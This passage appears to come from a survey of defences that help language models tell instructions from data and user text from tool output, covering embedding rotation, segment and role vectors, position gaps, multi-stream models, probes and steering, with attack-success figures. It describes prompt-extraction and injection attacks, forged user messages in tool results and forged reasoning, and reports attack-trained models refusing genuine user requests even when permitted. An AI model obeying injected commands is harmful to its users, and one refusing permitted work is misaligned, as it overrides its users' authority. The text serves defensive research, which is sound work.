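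The rotation adds no parameters, but the model has to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained attacks. They then placed an unrelated command in either the instruction or the data, and gave a model a high score if it carried out the command only when it was in the instruction. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rotation raised the six models' scores by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B).

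The rotation lowered average attack success on two tests with attacks hidden in data, from 14.7% to 4.9% on the first and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the second. On the second test, success fell from 33.4% to 9.6% in Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Against attacks by the user, the rotation lowered average success by about 9 points on two tests, by 2.7 points on a third and not at all on a fourth.

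Zverev and colleagues also tested segment vectors and found almost no benefit. In Llama 2 13B, attacks like those in the first table succeeded 45.3% of the time without the vectors and 44.2% with them. Wu and colleagues' figures for the same base model correspond to a fall from 49.4% to 33.7%. The rates without the vectors are similar, so a stronger baseline doesn't explain the disagreement. The benefit of a segment vector seems to depend on details of training, so a developer can't assume one will help.

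### Gaps between messages

A harness can also mark a boundary by skipping position numbers. Wang and colleagues did this after they found that their model recognised the system message by its place at the start. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. In the models they used, attention depends on the distance between positions, so the gap affects attention between every user token and every system token. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same.

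They chose d = 512 for Llama-3-8B and d = 256 for Gemma-2-9B, and fine-tuned both on examples without attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks resisted.

| Attack | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a summary of the prompt | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Telling the model to ignore the prompt | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Other attempts to extract the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
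| Forcing the answer "Access Granted" | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped a great deal against one kind of attack and less or not at all against the others. It reduced performance only slightly in ordinary use. Llama's accuracy on harmless password checks was 98% without a gap and 96% with the gap of 512.

These tests had a single boundary, between one system message and one user message. An agent's context may have hundreds. If the harness put a gap of 512 positions at each of 100 boundaries, it would use up 51,200 positions without adding any text. A gap also marks where a message begins but not who wrote it, so a model with several roles would still need the tag.

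### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each role its own stream of tokens, with its own position numbers, instead of putting all the roles in one sequence. At every step, the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one in each output stream. Each token can attend to everything from earlier steps in any stream. The assistant can therefore begin to answer while Priya is still typing.

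The model also learns a vector for each stream and adds it to the vector of every token in that stream, much like a segment embedding. This method requires a new format for the whole conversation. Natural data in this format is scarce, so the team had other language models rewrite existing conversations or produce new ones.

For the security tests, Su and colleagues fine-tuned two base models with separate system, user and assistant streams, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on the same data as one sequence. Neither version's training data included attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

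| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one sequence | Qwen2.5-7B, streams | Qwen3-4B, one sequence | Qwen3-4B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in data | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust, attacks from an online game | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf, extracting a secret | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

These are large improvements, but a model that obeys four in ten hidden commands is still unsafe for Priya's inbox. The comparison also changes the attention pattern, the positions and the input vectors at once, so any of them could have caused the improvements. The attacks arrived in the user stream, so the tests cover the boundary between user and system, not the one between user and tool. The team also converted a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to study whether extra streams make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but did not test it against injections.

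### Why a model may ignore the signal

A model may not learn to use a signal even if it is clear. As with role tags, style usually reveals the right role anyway, so ordinary training does little to make the model rely on a role vector. Panickssery and Ackerman describe a further risk. At the start of fine-tuning, the added vectors disturb a model that was trained without them, and the quickest way to reduce the disturbance may be for the model to learn to subtract them.

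Zverev and colleagues found signs of such a loss in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer. The probes were perfect at the input with both segment vectors and the rotation, because both methods put the difference there. Accuracy in later layers indicates whether the model preserves that difference. With segment vectors, accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning, but with the rotation it remained the highest throughout.

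The team also tested whether the model uses the difference. They took 1,000 examples with a command hidden in the data and gave the command's tokens unrotated vectors, as if they were part of an instruction. The model carried out the command almost twice as often, even though the words and their positions stayed the same. This is direct evidence that the rotation itself protects the model.

Of the remedies so far, only the rotation and the retested segment vectors come with measurements of internal separation.

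| Remedy | Models tested against attacks | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Segment vectors, Wu and colleagues | Llama models, 8 and 13 billion parameters | Behaviour |
| Role vectors, Panickssery and Ackerman | A Llama 3 model | Probabilities of replies |
| Rotation, *ASIDE* | Six models, 7 to 13 billion | Behaviour, probes and edited inputs |
| Position gaps, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Behaviour |
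| Streams, Su and colleagues | Qwen models, 4 and 7 billion | Behaviour |

Even the internal measurements concern whether text is an instruction or data, not who wrote it. A role probe could fill this gap. Ye and colleagues suggest using theirs to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more patterns. The most informative case would be a user-style request inside a tool result, where the style and the role vector indicate different roles.

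Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and streams did not test forged special tokens, an attack that works well on current models. A developer would probably have to combine the clearer authorship signal with training examples in which that signal contradicts the style of the text. The closest test of this is in the last row of the first table, where, after training with attacks, segment vectors raised resistance to a different placement of the injected text from 82.9% to 90.3%.

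### Recognising attacks or recognising roles

Companies already train their models to resist injections without changing the architecture. Ye and colleagues argue that this training mostly teaches a model to recognise known attacks, and that it has a downside.

Ye and colleagues start from *CoT Forgery*, an attack that puts imitated reasoning into a user message or tool result. Models accepted even absurd reasoning, such as that they were allowed to explain how to make cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt. Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). They infer that the model treats the text as its own conclusion and doesn't check it again. This trust makes reasoning useful, because a model that had to re-derive every conclusion would gain nothing from having reasoned.

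If a developer trains the model to be suspicious of such text, but the model still can't tell whose reasoning it is reading, it must also become suspicious of its own. It then spends effort checking its own thoughts, and its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do. Similarly, a model that learns to distrust commands to upload files may refuse when Priya asks for an upload, replacing her authority with its own judgement. Attackers can also keep rephrasing until they find wording that the model doesn't recognise.

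This training does lower measured attack success rates. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding attacks to the training data raised resistance from 50.6% to 99.2%, a far larger gain than any of the architectural changes produced. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a commercial model, GPT-5-Mini. Reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions of different rank made it more robust to prompt injection, and it reached the ceiling of an internal test with attacks that try to make agents send malicious emails. Such training can also help against commands that don't pretend to come from someone else, which clearer roles alone may not stop.

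However, the attacks in that internal test did not adapt to the new model. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human attackers who could adapt reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

Tests of large models in 2026 support their view that a model can resist familiar attacks without knowing who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues built a set of simple office tasks in which a tool result contained a forged user message. The forgery succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time against every other model. In AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out forged requests 96% as often as real ones, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 66%.

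The same tests provide less evidence about the predicted distrust of legitimate text. In the simple tasks, every model made the right tool call in more than 95% of clean runs, so none was noticeably suspicious of ordinary requests. But when real users asked for the tasks that AgentDojo assigns to its attackers, the models carried out only 29% to 67% of them. We would expect this from Ye and colleagues' argument, since these requests resemble attacks. However, some of the requests, such as forwarding a security code and then deleting the email, would look suspicious from anyone, and a model may also fail because the task is hard.

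Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment is better evidence of a drawback, because the trained model kept refusing even when the system message lifted the restriction. However, the experiment covered only one older model and one kind of training. To measure the drawback in a current model, a developer could take versions from before and after attack training and compare how they respond to genuine user requests that resemble attacks. Role probes on both versions would show whether the training also improved the model's perception of roles.

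### Correcting the role at run time

The harness could also correct a model's activations as the model processes text, without retraining. The harness has the airline's email labeled as a tool result, so it could push the activations of those tokens away from "user" and towards "tool".

Pushing every token by the same amount could move ordinary tool text to a position where the model has never seen it. Suppose ordinary tool text has a position of 1 along the direction from tool to user, and a forged request has a position of 7. Subtracting 5 from every token moves the forgery to 2 but also moves the ordinary text to −4. Capping tool text at 2 would move the forgery to 2 and leave the ordinary text at 1. Lu and colleagues used a similar cap to keep models near the assistant persona.

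No published test has applied such a cap to every message in an agent's context, but parts of the idea have some support. The CAMBRIA team's vector stopped gpt-oss-20b from obeying one injected command, and the steering method in *TrustMI* made injections succeed less often in six models by lowering their trust in tool results. Without fine-tuning, Panickssery and Ackerman's role vectors weakened many-shot jailbreaks and had little effect on ordinary conversations, but they also made the model less likely to refuse when it should. Only fine-tuning removed this side effect.

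The choice of direction matters too. Mogford could raise or lower a probe's reading without much effect on compliance, so a harness might correct the reading without changing the model's behaviour. Steering along a direction that does control behaviour could still remove an ability the model needs, such as recognising a customer's requests in a chat that a tool returns. A fair test would therefore count both the forged commands that the model obeys and the customer requests that it misreports.
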